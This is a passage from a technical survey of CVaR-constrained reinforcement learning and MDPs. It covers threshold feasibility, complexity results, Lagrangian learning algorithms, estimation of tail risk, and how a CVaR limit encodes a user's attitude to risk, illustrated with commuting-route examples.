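The error arises because the decomposition chooses the action after the opponent has chosen z, the share of the tail in state 1. The opponent would choose z = 1 against the certain cost, for a cost of 100, and z = 0.4 against the gamble, for a cost of 114. But at z = 1 the decomposition switches to the gamble, which costs only 60 on average there. A real policy has to use one action or the other and can't react to z, which exists only in the calculation. A finer grid leaves the gap unchanged. The two actions also tie at z = 0.6, so the method may return the gamble, whose CVaR is 114.

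Two months earlier, Ding and Feinberg (2023) had argued in *Sequential Optimization of CVaR* that the 2015 method computed the correct values and only its procedure for extracting a policy needed repair. The counterexample disproves this because the value itself is wrong. Hau and colleagues stress that the decomposition remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and that methods based on the accumulated cost, such as Bäuerle and Ott's, are unaffected.

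Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause in the evaluation step. When a policy's actions depend on the calculated tail share, the conditions needed for a correct evaluation can contradict each other. The method then underestimates the policy's CVaR of cost. They also found an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting tail share. Training one policy for all levels of caution is therefore flawed in principle, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level needed.

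The flawed 2015 equation is still useful because its exact solution is a lower bound on β_min. Letting the policy react to the opponent can only lower the result. The true CVaR of any actual policy is an upper bound. In the counterexample, the decomposition gives 96 and the policy with a certain cost has a CVaR of 100, so β_min lies between 96 and 100. A threshold of 100 can therefore be met, but a threshold of 96 may be impossible.

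### How hard the yes-or-no question is

A user with a particular β in mind may need to know only whether some policy keeps CVaR at or below β, not the value of β_min. How quickly the computing time grows with the size of the MDP depends mainly on how a run incurs its cost.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, studied runs whose value depends only on the final state they reach, and runs whose value is the long-run average per step. For a single cost, they can decide in polynomial time whether a threshold can be met, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their method describes a policy by the expected number of times it uses each action and the probability that it ends in each final state. These quantities satisfy linear equations, because every run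 that enters a state must leave it or end there. CVaR is also linear in them once the VaR is known. The VaR must be the value of one of the final states, so the method solves one linear program for each value. The three routes have five possible outcomes (20, 28, 40, 50 and 120 minutes), so five small linear programs would be enough.

A limit on the expected cost adds only one more linear inequality, so the combined question can still be answered in polynomial time. For the driver, no single route has both a CVaR of at most 60 minutes and a mean of at most 29, but the random mixture of A and B from the previous section does. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show with a similar example that combined limits can require randomising. They also prove that, with a CVaR limit alone, a policy without memory or randomness is always enough in these two cases.

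Deciding whether the thresholds can be met becomes much harder when many separate costs each have their own CVaR limit. Křetínský and Meggendorfer proved this problem NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known. Their proof uses the fact that a mixture of two options can have a worse CVaR than either. If two options both meet a limit exactly and every mixture of them violates it, the policy has to commit to one. Such choices can encode a logic puzzle in which each variable is either true or false. For values that depend on the final state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of costs, so this result does not affect a driver who limits only fuel and time.

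Most of the problems in this literature belong to neither case, because costs add up along the way. Meggendorfer treats the undiscounted total of non-negative whole-number costs until the run reaches a goal. His method also tries every candidate VaR, but the VaR can now be exponentially large in the number of states, so the computing time can be exponential too. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) reaches a similar result by the same route. Meggendorfer conjectures, without proof, that no essentially faster method exists. The VaR of an optimal policy never exceeds the CVaR of any policy, so once the search has found a policy with a CVaR of 40, it can ignore every candidate above 40. He also notes that his linear program can be adapted to solve the constrained problem, finding the best expected cost under a CVaR limit.

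| Cost of a run | Limits | Time needed to decide feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the final state, or long-run average | CVaR, mean and VaR of one cost | Polynomial |
| Value of the final state | CVaR of many costs | NP-complete, but polynomial for a fixed number of costs |
| Long-run average | CVaR of many costs | NP-hard |
| Undiscounted total, no negative costs | CVaR of one cost | At most exponential |
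| Undiscounted total, positive and negative costs | CVaR of one cost | No algorithm known in 2024 |

The last row comes from Piribauer and Baier's *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023). They showed that an algorithm for this case would also solve the Positivity problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence, such as the Fibonacci numbers, ever becomes negative. When the final version of their paper appeared in 2024, nobody knew whether any algorithm could answer that for every such sequence. The difficulty arises only when there is no limit on how long runs can be. If every run ends within T steps, as the constrained formulation by Chow and colleagues assumes, there are finitely many histories, so an exhaustive search always finishes, though it may take far too long.

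These are worst cases, and typical models can be much easier. Meggendorfer tested linear programming and a method based on value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimates for all states until they settle. The value-iteration method took 3 seconds to minimise the CVaR of the worst 10% of runs on a model of a network protocol with 138,130 states. On a grid-navigation problem with 12,796 states it took 221 seconds, compared with 15 seconds to minimise the expected cost. Linear programming ran out of memory on the first model and took more than an hour on the second. For models of this kind, it is realistic to compute β_min before choosing a threshold if the transition probabilities are known. A learning system usually doesn't know them.

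### When the policy class is too small

β_min is a minimum over the allowed policies, so excluding some of them can raise it and can never lower it. A threshold that is feasible for the MDP may then be infeasible for the system that has to meet it.

Suppose the driver's first leg takes 10 minutes on 90% of days and 40 minutes on the other 10%. From the junction, a side road always takes 22 minutes. A bridge takes 5 minutes when open and 95 minutes when closed, which happens with probability 0.1, so it averages 14 minutes.

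| Choice at the junction | Mean total | CVaR (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the bridge | 27 | 108 |
| Always the side road | 35 | 62 |
| Bridge after a slow start, side road otherwise | 34.2 | 54 |

After a slow start, the day is already among the worst 10%, so only the average remaining time matters, and the bridge is faster on average. After a quick start, the bridge could turn a good day into a very bad one, so the side road is better. A driver who remembers the first leg can therefore reach a CVaR of 54. A policy that depends only on the current location can't do better than 62, even if it chooses at random, because taking the bridge with probability q gives a CVaR of 62 + 46q. A limit of 58 minutes is therefore feasible only for a driver who remembers the first leg. The slack point is 108 with or without memory, because the policy with the lowest mean doesn't need it.

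Meggendorfer constructed an example in which the best policy needs memory that grows exponentially with problem size. Most learning methods allow much less memory. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) lists several earlier methods that use memoryless policies and perform well in practice. Good average performance on test problems is somewhat reassuring, but it does not help a user whose threshold lies between the two minimums, as 58 does here.

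In some problems, a rule that ignores the history can still attain the best possible CVaR. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) covers the case where the only decision is when to stop and collect a payoff, as with an option that the holder can exercise on any of several dates. The payoff depends only on the date and the current price, so the rule needs no other information.

A neural network also restricts the policies. Even if it receives the running cost as an input, a small network can represent only some of the rules that map states to actions, and the best rule may not be among them. The constrained formulation assumes that some policy the network can represent is strictly feasible. This assumption can fail for a particular network even when the MDP has many strictly feasible policies. A training run that never satisfies the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is below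 β_min, because the network may be too small or training may have missed a good policy that the network could represent.

### Certifying a threshold with a known policy

To prove that a threshold is infeasible, one must show that no policy meets it. A single policy that meets the threshold is enough to prove it feasible, and sometimes there is an obvious candidate.

In their portfolio problem, Hu and colleagues assume that some trading strategy has a finite cost and satisfies the CVaR limit. They show that this holds if the investor is free not to trade and not trading meets the limit at a finite cost. With no other income, an investor who never trades earns only interest, so the final wealth is certain. Suppose the investor starts with 100 and the interest rate is zero. Not trading always leaves 100, so a requirement that the worst 5% of outcomes leave at least 90 on average is feasible.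 The requirement is also met with room to spare, which matters because the guarantees for their algorithm rely on a strict version of feasibility.

The condition is less helpful when the investor has risky income that no traded asset can fully offset. Without trading, final wealth is then uncertain, and its CVaR may exceed the limit. Trading might still hedge enough of the risk to meet the limit, but the investor would have to find such a strategy to know.

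The same reasoning applies wherever the CVaR of one policy is easy to compute. Route C always takes 40 minutes, so every threshold from 40 upwards can be met, and here 40 happens to be β_min. In the casino, never betting always leaves 5 units, so a requirement of 5 units in the worst runs can be met. At α = 0.8145 the gambler can achieve 6.50, so a user who relied on the safe policy alone would not know that requirements between 5 and 6.50 can also be met.

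## What learning algorithms do with a given threshold

A learning algorithm usually starts without the transition probabilities, so it can't compute β_min and β_0 in advance. It keeps β fixed while it repeatedly runs a policy, observes the costs and adjusts the policy.

### One iteration, step by step

The simplest algorithm by Chow and colleagues tracks the policy parameters θ, the auxiliary variable ν and the multiplier λ. Each iteration has four steps.

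1. Follow the current policy for N runs and record the totals 𝒢 and 𝒥 of each run.
2. Update ν. With p̂ for the share of runs in which 𝒥 is at least ν, the new value is $\nu-\zeta_3\,\lambda\big(1-\hat p/(1-\alpha)\big)$.
3. Update the policy. Count each run as if it had cost $\mathcal{G}+\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\max(\mathcal{J}-\nu,0)$, and change θ by a step of size ζ₂ that makes the actions in cheap runs more likely and those in expensive runs less likely.
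4. Update λ. The new value is $\lambda+\zeta_1(\hat H-\beta)$, where Ĥ is ν plus the average excess over ν divided by 1 − α. Keep the result between 0 and a cap, λ_max.

Suppose the driver's current policy always takes route A, with ν = 30, λ = 0.1 and a limit of 50 minutes at α = 0.9. In a typical batch of 100 runs, 95 take 20 minutes and 5 take 120. Only 5% of the runs reach ν, rather than the intended 10%, so step 2 lowers ν. Step 3 counts each two-hour trip as 120 + 0.1 × 10 × 90 = 210 minutes and each short trip as 20. In step 4, Ĥ is 30 + 10 × 4.5 = 75, which exceeds the limit by 25, so λ rises by 25 times its step size. The true CVaR is 70, and the estimate is 5 minutes too high because ν has not yet fallen to 20.

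The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that ν changes fastest and λ slowest. For example, step sizes in iteration k of $k^{-0.6}$ for ν, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $1/k$ for λ satisfy the conditions, and by iteration 10,000 the step size for ν is about 40 times that for λ. This separation simplifies the convergence proof, which can treat λ as constant while the policy adapts, and treat λ and the policy as constant while ν moves to the VaR of the current policy.

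β appears only in step 4, the update of λ. The same is true of the first algorithm by Prashanth, which simulates one run per iteration and uses the limit K_α only to update the multiplier. It differs in how it tracks the VaR. At α = 0.9, its estimate falls by one small step after a run below it and rises by nine such steps after a run at or above it, so it comes to rest where one run in ten is above. λ plays no part in that update, whereas Chow and colleagues multiply the whole change in ν by λ.

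### Slack, binding and infeasible limits

Assume for now that step 3 always finds the best policy for the current λ. For the driver, that is the route with the lowest penalised cost, the mean plus λ times the CVaR.

| λ | Route A | Route B | Route C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 30.2 | 40 | A |
| 0.2 | 39 | 40.2 | 48 | A |
| 0.5 | 60 | 55.2 | 60 | B |
| 1 | 95 | 80.2 | 80 | C |

Route B overtakes A at λ = 0.26, and C overtakes B at λ = 0.98.

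If the limit β is 80 minutes, all three routes have a CVaR below it. Step 4 therefore lowers λ in every iteration until it reaches 0, and the driver takes route A as if there were no limit. Once λ is 0, ν stops changing, because its update contains λ as a factor. For instance, ν may stop at 30, where Ĥ is 75, still under the limit. The final ν is then not the policy's VaR, which is 20.

With a binding limit of 50 minutes and λ starting at 0, the driver first takes route A, whose CVaR is 20 minutes above the limit. Once λ rises past 0.26, the driver switches to route B and the gap in step 4 becomes exactly zero. Any λ between 0.26 and 0.98 gives this outcome, so the final value depends on where λ started and how large its steps were.

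With a limit of 60 minutes, λ settles near 0.26, but the policy keeps switching between routes A and B. When λ is just above 0.26, the policy is B, whose CVaR of 50 is well within the limit, so λ falls. When λ is just below 0.26, the policy is A, whose CVaR of 70 violates the limit, so λ rises again.

With an infeasible limit of 30 minutes, even route C has a CVaR 10 minutes above β, so λ rises by at least ten times its step size in every iteration. Because the step sizes add up to infinity, λ eventually reaches any finite cap. The algorithm then doubles the cap and restarts the loop. It returns a result only when λ settles below the cap, so it never returns one for this limit.

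As λ grows, the mean matters less relative to the CVaR, and the policy approaches the one that minimises CVaR alone. A driver who stops the program after a long time therefore gets route C, even though they may have entered 30 hoping for a little more caution than usual.

Doubling the cap on λ helps when the limit is feasible. If the driver sets a limit of 50 and a cap of 0.2, λ stops at 0.2 with route A still the cheapest, and the policy violates the limit. Chow and colleagues call a point like this a spurious fixed point. Doubling the cap to 0.4 removes it, because λ can then rise past 0.26.

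A driver who knows one policy that meets the limit with room to spare can also work out an upper bound on λ. Route C's CVaR is 10 minutes below the limit of 50, and its mean is 15 minutes above the lowest possible mean. The λ that the algorithm is looking for therefore can't exceed 15/10 = 1.5 minutes of mean per minute of CVaR. At any larger λ, route C would have a lower Lagrangian than any policy can have at λ = 0, so that λ could not be the maximiser. A λ well above 1.5 is a sign that the search for a policy has gone wrong.

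### A feasible limit that the algorithm never meets

Step 3 makes small changes to the current policy, so it finds a local optimum, which may not be the best policy for the current λ. On the three routes, this alone makes the algorithm fail.

Suppose the policy takes route A every day, and the algorithm tries route B on 1% of days. The mean rises slightly, and the CVaR rises from 70 to about 70.5, because journeys of 28 and 50 minutes replace 20-minute journeys in the tail while almost all the two-hour trips remain. A small share of route C also raises the CVaR. Either change therefore raises both parts of the penalised cost, which pushes the algorithm back to pure A however large λ is. Adding more B begins to lower the CVaR only after its share exceeds about 5%.

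If λ starts at 0 and the step sizes are well separated, the algorithm first learns route A and stays there. With a limit of 50 minutes, λ climbs to its cap and the cap keeps doubling without end, as it would if no route met the limit, even though routes B and C both do. If λ instead starts at 2 and the policy initially gives each route an equal chance, the algorithm first learns route C. λ then falls to just below 0.98, the policy moves to B, and the search ends with the right answer.

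Chow and colleagues argue that λ stays bounded, since "otherwise we can conclude that the problem is infeasible". This follows only if the policy step finds the global optimum, but they prove only that the policy is locally optimal. They also assume in the proof that this policy changes continuously with λ, whereas the driver's best route jumps. A λ that keeps growing is therefore a reason to restart from a different policy before abandoning the risk limit.

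### Reporting that no option meets the limit

Bandit algorithms can explicitly handle limits that are impossible to meet. They deal with the one-step version of the constrained problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and learns about an arm's costs only by choosing it. When no arm meets the limit, the goal defined by Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) is to play the arm with the lowest CVaR.

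*Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) gives an algorithm for this problem. In each round it draws a plausible mean and spread for every arm, based on the costs seen so far, and computes the CVaR each draw implies. It then plays the arm with the lowest drawn mean among those whose drawn CVaR is within the limit. If there are none, it plays the arm with the lowest drawn CVaR. At the end it reports whether the problem appears feasible. The driver with a limit of 30 minutes would therefore get route C and a message that the limit can't be met.

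A user can't fully rely on that message, because the algorithm bases it only on the last round's random draws, so the answer can vary by chance when the best arm's CVaR is close to the limit. The printed formula for the CVaR of a normally distributed cost is also wrong. It multiplies the mean by α/(1 − α), which is 19 at α = 0.95, but the correct multiplier is 1. A user would have to correct this before comparing the result with a limit. The algorithm's general design does not depend on the formula, and it gives the player a defined action and an exit in the infeasible case, which the policy-gradient algorithm lacks.

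Arms are easier to search than policies because the player can try every arm, whereas even a small MDP has far too many policies to test one by one.

### Two experiments with fixed limits

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a buyer who must purchase goods within 20 steps. The price starts at 1. At each step it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35, and each step of waiting costs 0.1. They discounted costs with γ = 0.95 and set the CVaR threshold β to 3 at confidence level α = 0.95. They used 500,000 simulated runs per batch and ran each finished policy 10,000 more times to measure its costs.

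In the table, PG is the policy-gradient algorithm above. AC is actor-critic, a variant that learns an estimate of future costs and uses it to update the policy after every step instead of after whole runs. The actor-critic policies with a limit also take the running cost as an input. SPSA estimates the slope for ν from two nearby values.

| Algorithm | Limit | Mean cost | CVaR (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
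| PG | None | 1.177 | 4.464 |
| PG-CVaR | CVaR at most 3 | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| PG-CC | At most 5% of runs reach 3 | 1.994 | 2.058 |
| AC | None | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| AC-CVaR | CVaR at most 3 | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| AC-CVaR-SPSA | CVaR at most 3 | 1.326 | 2.145 |
| AC-VaR | At most 5% of runs reach 3 | 1.817 | 4.006 |

All three algorithms with a CVaR limit stayed well below it. With a limit of 3, PG-CVaR produced a policy with a CVaR of 2.000 and a mean cost 70% higher than that of the unconstrained policy. The actor-critic versions had mean costs only about 20% above that of their unconstrained counterpart.

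AC-VaR had the worst tail of the constrained algorithms. Its VaR of 2.3 satisfied its limit, but its mean and CVaR were both higher than those of the actor-critic policy with no limit. The VaR limit restricted how often bad runs occurred, but not how large their costs were.

Chow and colleagues attribute the unused allowance to local optima and cite other papers with the same problem. Under their theory, if the CVaR is strictly below β at a point to which the algorithm can properly converge, λ must be 0 there and the policy is a local minimum of the mean cost alone. So if PG-CVaR did converge, it stopped at a policy with a mean of 1.997 that no small change could improve, although the unconstrained run had found one with a mean of 1.177. They don't report the final λ, which would have helped to confirm this.

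They add that, because CVaR is convex, one can always combine the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one to match the threshold at a lower mean cost. This works for a buyer who can split the order. If waiting costs scale with the size of the order, putting 40% of it under the PG policy and 60% under PG-CVaR gives a CVaR of at most 0.4 × 4.464 + 0.6 × 2.000, or 2.99, and lowers the mean cost from 1.997 to 1.67. Choosing between the two policies at random may work less well, because the CVaR of a random mixture is at least the weighted average of the two CVaRs and can be higher, as with the mixture of routes A and B. Some random mixture still has a CVaR of exactly 3, but it may use the PG policy less.

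The printed description of the experiment cannot be right. It sets the purchase cost to the larger of the current price and 5, so every run would cost at least 3.07 after discounting, which is above the limit of 3 and above every mean in the table. Using the smaller of the two numbers does not fix the problem, because buying immediately would then always cost exactly 1 and beat all seven policies on both measures. Either other parameters differ from the ones printed or every algorithm failed to find this policy. The table is still usable as evidence that achieved CVaR can be well below β, but readers cannot compute β_min or β_0 from the paper to see where 3 lies between them.

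In the second experiment, the algorithm picked one of four classes of advertisement on each of a user's 15 visits, to maximise the average discounted number of clicks per user. An Adobe simulator, fitted to data from a large company's website, generated the users. The limit of β = −0.12 required the worst 5% of users to average at least 0.12 discounted clicks.

| Algorithm | Limit | Mean clicks | Reported CVaR, in clicks |
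|---|---|---|---|
| PG | None | 0.396 | 0.037 |
| PG-CVaR | At least 0.12 | 0.287 | 0.126 |
| AC | None | 0.581 | 0 |
| AC-CVaR | At least 0.12 | 0.253 | 0.137 |

Here both constrained algorithms appear to narrowly meet the limit, but doing so reduces clicks by 28% for PG and 56% for AC. However, the last column can't be an average over the worst 5% of users. With γ = 0.98, even a single click on the last visit counts as 0.75. If the worst 5% averaged more than zero, over 95% of all users would have clicked at least once and the mean would be above 0.71, but every mean in the table is below 0.6.

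The numbers fit an average over the worst 95% of users. For PG-CVaR, the remaining 5% would then average about 3.3 clicks, which is consistent with the paper's VaR of 1.795. Chow and colleagues set α = 0.05 for this experiment after using 0.95 for the other, so a mix-up between tail share and confidence level would explain the results. In that case the limit applied to nearly all users rather than to the worst-served ones. Under each of the four policies, at least 23% of users never clicked, so the true average over the worst 5% was zero and no policy met the stated requirement of 0.12.

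### How many runs it takes to check a limit

An algorithm compares β with an estimate of CVaR that depends only on the runs in the tail. At α = 0.95, that is one run in twenty. The final test of the buyer's policies used 10,000 runs, so 500 of them determined the CVaR.

Small batches give CVaR estimates that are too low on average. If the driver estimates the CVaR of route A at α = 0.9 from ten trips, the estimate is the length of the longest trip. In 60% of such batches no two-hour trip occurs and the estimate is 20 minutes, and in the other 40% it is 120 minutes. The average estimate is 60 minutes, 10 below the true value. With 100 trips, the driver still has a 26% chance of seeing at most three two-hour trips, in which case the estimate is 50 minutes or less and route A wrongly passes a limit of 50.

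A general guarantee follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between the observed and the true distribution of a random quantity. If all costs lie within a range of width R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha+\frac{R}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where the hat marks the estimate from N independent runs of a fixed policy. The factor 1/(1 − α) comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which multiplies any error in the expected excess by that amount.

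The range R is 100 minutes for the three routes. To be 95% sure that the true CVaR is at most 5 minutes above the estimate, the driver needs about 60,000 trips at α = 0.9 and about 240,000 at α = 0.95. These numbers are large because the bound holds for every distribution with that range. If the driver knew that route A has two possible outcomes, a normal approximation would give about 5,100 trips, which is still 14 years of daily driving. It is easy to collect this many runs in a simulator, but usually not on a physical robot or in a hospital.

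The guarantee also requires runs that were not used to choose the policy. A training algorithm fits the policy to its training runs, so the policy tends to look safer on those runs than it is. Chow and colleagues avoided this by running new simulations of each finished policy. Leaving a margin is a cruder protection. If the error bound is 5 minutes, a driver who needs a CVaR of at most 50 minutes would accept only estimates of 45 or less.

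Scarce tail runs slow down learning as well as checking. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* explains that algorithms minimising CVaR alone update the policy using only the worst runs in a batch, so they learn nothing from the rest. In the constrained problem, this affects only the penalty, because the mean cost still uses every run. The penalty can even vanish. On route B all the tail runs take 50 minutes, so if ν has settled at 50, no run exceeds it and the penalty doesn't push step 3 towards route C, whatever the limit. The paper proposes adding a second objective, the average VaR over the tail, which an algorithm can learn from all the runs. This speeds up training without changing the meaning of the CVaR objective.

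### Estimating the far tail

Importance sampling simulates rare runs more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. For example, a simulator of route A could produce two-hour trips half the time instead of 5% of the time. Each two-hour trip would then have weight 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each short trip 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate stays correct on average, and half the simulated trips provide information about the tail.

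Prashanth proposed importance sampling for CVaR constraints because estimating CVaR takes longer as α approaches 1. The exact weights require the transition probabilities, which a learning algorithm doesn't know, so Prashanth computes the weights from the policy's action probabilities instead and calls this a heuristic. This version can make bad runs more common only if different actions would cause them. It can't make accidents on route A more frequent, for instance, because the driver's choices don't affect them. Chow and colleagues list importance sampling as future work.

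Another approach fits a curve to the moderately bad runs and extrapolates. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used it at α = 0.999, where 100,000 runs contain only 100 tail runs. Extreme value theory implies that, for many distributions, the excesses over a high cut-off u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ that determines how heavy the tail is. If the cut-off is the cost that 5% of runs exceed, 5,000 runs contribute to the fit instead of 100. The fitted curve then gives

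$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\Big),$$

where s is the share of runs above u divided by 1 − α, here 0.05/0.001 = 50.

The extrapolation is sensitive to the shape. With u = 50 and σ = 10, a shape of 0.2 gives a CVaR of 137 and a shape of 0.3 gives 171. A user with a limit of 150 would accept the policy with a shape of 0.2 and reject it with a shape of 0.3. The method also needs a smooth tail, so it would fail on route A, where the only bad outcome is a jump to 120 minutes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin test whether the Pareto curve fits and use the ordinary estimate if it doesn't, but they stress that passing the test does not prove the curve is right.

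In one experiment, two neural networks learned to hedge an option by trading the underlying asset to offset what the option's seller may owe. One network minimised the ordinary estimate of CVaR and the other the extrapolated one. On 100,000 fresh price paths they performed about equally well, with the same mean loss of −1.31 and maximum losses of 50.1 and 48.8. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the mean loss was 17.5 for the ordinary estimate and 10.0 for the extrapolated one. This advantage persisted at all four training set sizes, from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. The networks minimised CVaR rather than keeping it below a limit, so the experiment supports the extrapolated estimate but does not test whether it makes a constraint easier to meet.

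### CVaR limits in deep reinforcement learning

People who use deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, often choose tight limits. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) analyses how the usual estimators behave as the tail share ε shrinks. It measures the noise in an estimate by its relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the true value. For a fixed policy and N runs, the relative variance of the CVaR constraint is of order 1/(εN), under technical conditions that include a limit proportional to the quantity it constrains. For the same relative precision, estimating the constraint for the worst 2% therefore takes about five times as many runs as for the worst 10%, and for the worst 0.1% it takes about a hundred times as many. The noise in the policy update grows at the same rate. In a test on a small grid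 world, the measured noise for a CVaR method rose as ε fell, as the analysis predicted.

Their alternative, Canary, uses only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the cost, which every run helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, whatever its distribution. Canary requires that

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\le\ell,$$

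where ℓ is the cost limit. The left side is the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have, so a policy that passes also satisfies a CVaR limit of ℓ.

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), an older method from Yang and colleagues (2021), also uses the mean and standard deviation but assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. Its multiplier of σ is therefore smaller, at 1.75 instead of 3 when ε = 0.1 and 2.4 instead of 7 when ε = 0.02.

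| Route | True CVaR (α = 0.9) | Assuming a normal distribution | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 63.2 | 90.4 |
| B | 50 | 41.8 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With a limit of 45 minutes, an algorithm that assumes normally distributed costs accepts route B, although the route's true CVaR is 50. With a limit of 80 minutes, an algorithm that uses the Cantelli bound rejects route A, although the route's true CVaR is 70. In both cases the algorithm enforces a different limit from the one the user set, and the size of the difference depends on the shape of the cost distribution.

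Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with two deep learning methods that have a CVaR constraint. CPPO, from 2022, adjusts a multiplier as Chow and colleagues did. CVaR-CPO, from 2025, learns an estimate of the whole cost distribution and limits how far each update can change the policy. In the three simulated tasks, a four-legged robot ran on a limited battery, a robot navigated around hazards, and an agent crossed a frozen lake. The target was for at most 2% of runs to exceed the cost limit. Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times from different random starting points. The table gives the average share of runs over the limit in the second half of training and, in brackets, the percentage of the 30 training attempts that met the target.

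| Task (cost limit) | CPPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with battery (150) | 4.8% (3%) | 3.8% (0%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| Navigation (100) | 4.5% (47%) | 1.5% (87%) | 1.1% (87%) |
| Frozen lake (5.5) | 35.4% (0%) | 2.0% (53%) | 1.6% (87%) |

Tangri and Calliess don't report the achieved CVaR, but the share of runs that exceed ℓ can reveal a violation. If the worst 2% of runs average at most ℓ, then at most 2% of runs can exceed ℓ, so a share above 2% means that the policy violated its CVaR limit. On the battery task, CPPO violated the limit in nearly all attempts and CVaR-CPO in all of them. A share below 2% does not prove that the policy met the limit, since a few runs with very high costs could still push the CVaR over it.

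Canary's inventors ran the comparison and chose the tasks and limits, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. It still shows that a method with an explicit CVaR constraint can finish training violating a limit that another method meets on the same task. Canary met the target in every attempt on the battery task, so at least some networks could comply.

Canary's safety reduced its performance. On the battery task its average reward was 81, compared with 123 for CVaR-CPO and 1,321 for an unconstrained method. On the frozen lake it was 0.67, compared with 0.93 for CVaR-CPO and 1.0 for the unconstrained method. Some of this loss arose because the bound overestimated the real tail. On the battery task, 0.2% of runs exceeded the limit, a tenth of the share the user had allowed.

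The normal assumption errs in the other direction, and by much more. The cost limit was about six standard deviations above the mean cost of the trained policies on the battery task, and about five on the navigation task. Violations would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, but they occurred about two million times more often than that on the battery task and thirty thousand times more often on the navigation task.

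## Why a threshold that can be met may not express the intended attitude to risk

An algorithm can meet a feasible threshold exactly and still produce a policy that the user would not have chosen. The single number β does not specify how rare an outcome must be to count as bad, how much worse a disaster is than a delay, how much extra expected cost the user would accept for a safer tail, or how the policy should respond to information that arrives after the user has set the limit.

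### Which days count as bad

A driver who wants bad days to average at most 70 minutes also has to decide which days count as bad. Route A's CVaR is 70 minutes at α = 0.9 but 120 at α = 0.95, so it meets the limit only at the lower level. In a year of 250 working days, CVaR at α = 0.9 is the average of the 25 slowest days, while at α = 0.95 it is the average of the slowest 12 or 13, which on route A are typically all two-hour days.

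The choice of α also determines which route is safest. Route A's CVaR is 20 + 5/t when t is at least 0.05, and route B's is 28 + 2.2/t when t is at least 0.1, where t is the tail share 1 − α. Route A has the lowest CVaR of the three up to α = 0.65, B from there to about 0.82, and C above that. Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore makes B safer than C, at 39 minutes against 40, though a driver may think of the change as a technical adjustment.

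Setting two CVaR limits removes some of the ambiguity. A limit of 70 minutes at α = 0.9 together with one of 100 minutes at α = 0.95 rules out route A. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev proposed setting CVaR limits at several confidence levels to shape the distribution of a portfolio's losses. But each extra limit is another number to choose, and there may be no solution that meets two limits at once, even if each can be met alone.

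### Disasters and delays with the same CVaR

Suppose a fourth route takes 20 minutes on 90% of days and 70 minutes on the other 10%. Its mean is 25 and its CVaR at α = 0.9 is 70, both the same as for route A. Route A sometimes takes two hours and the fourth route never does, but no threshold at this confidence level can separate them.

They belong to the family of routes that take 20 minutes, plus a delay of M minutes with probability 5/M, where M is at least 50.

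| Delay M (minutes) | Probability | Longest journey (minutes) | Mean | CVaR (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 70 | 25 | 70 |
| 100 | 5% | 120 | 25 | 70 |
| 500 | 1% | 520 | 25 | 70 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 25 | 70 |

The last route strands the driver for three and a half days about once every four working years. It ties with the others because CVaR counts each delay in proportion to its length, and a delay that is ten times as long is also ten times as rare. A driver who thinks an eight-hour delay is more than ten times as bad as a 50-minute one can't express this with β.

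Raising α changes which routes tie but does not solve the problem. At α = 0.95, the CVaR of the first route stays at 70 and the CVaR of the other three rises to 120, so the two-hour route still ties with the three-day one. At any α, all routes in this family with a delay probability of at most 1 − α have the same CVaR.

CVaR averages over the worst runs, which is the right measure for a delivery company that pays customers a fixed amount for every late minute, because a delay ten times as long costs it ten times as much. The average would not suit a company that loses the customer after one very late delivery.

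### The price that a threshold implies

A limit on CVaR also sets a price for safety, which the user never states. The price is the multiplier λ. In the augmented MDP described earlier, the best policy for fixed ν and λ minimises the expected cost plus λ/(1 − α) times the expected excess over ν. When the cost to be minimised is also the cost under the limit, call it Z, this policy minimises the expected value of

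$$u(Z)=Z+\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\max(Z-\nu,0).$$

This is an expected-utility problem in which u measures how bad a cost is. Each unit of cost counts once up to ν and 1 + λ/(1 − α) times beyond it, so the graph of u is straight on either side of a kink at ν. Because it is straight beyond the kink, the driver discussed above could not separate delays from disasters.

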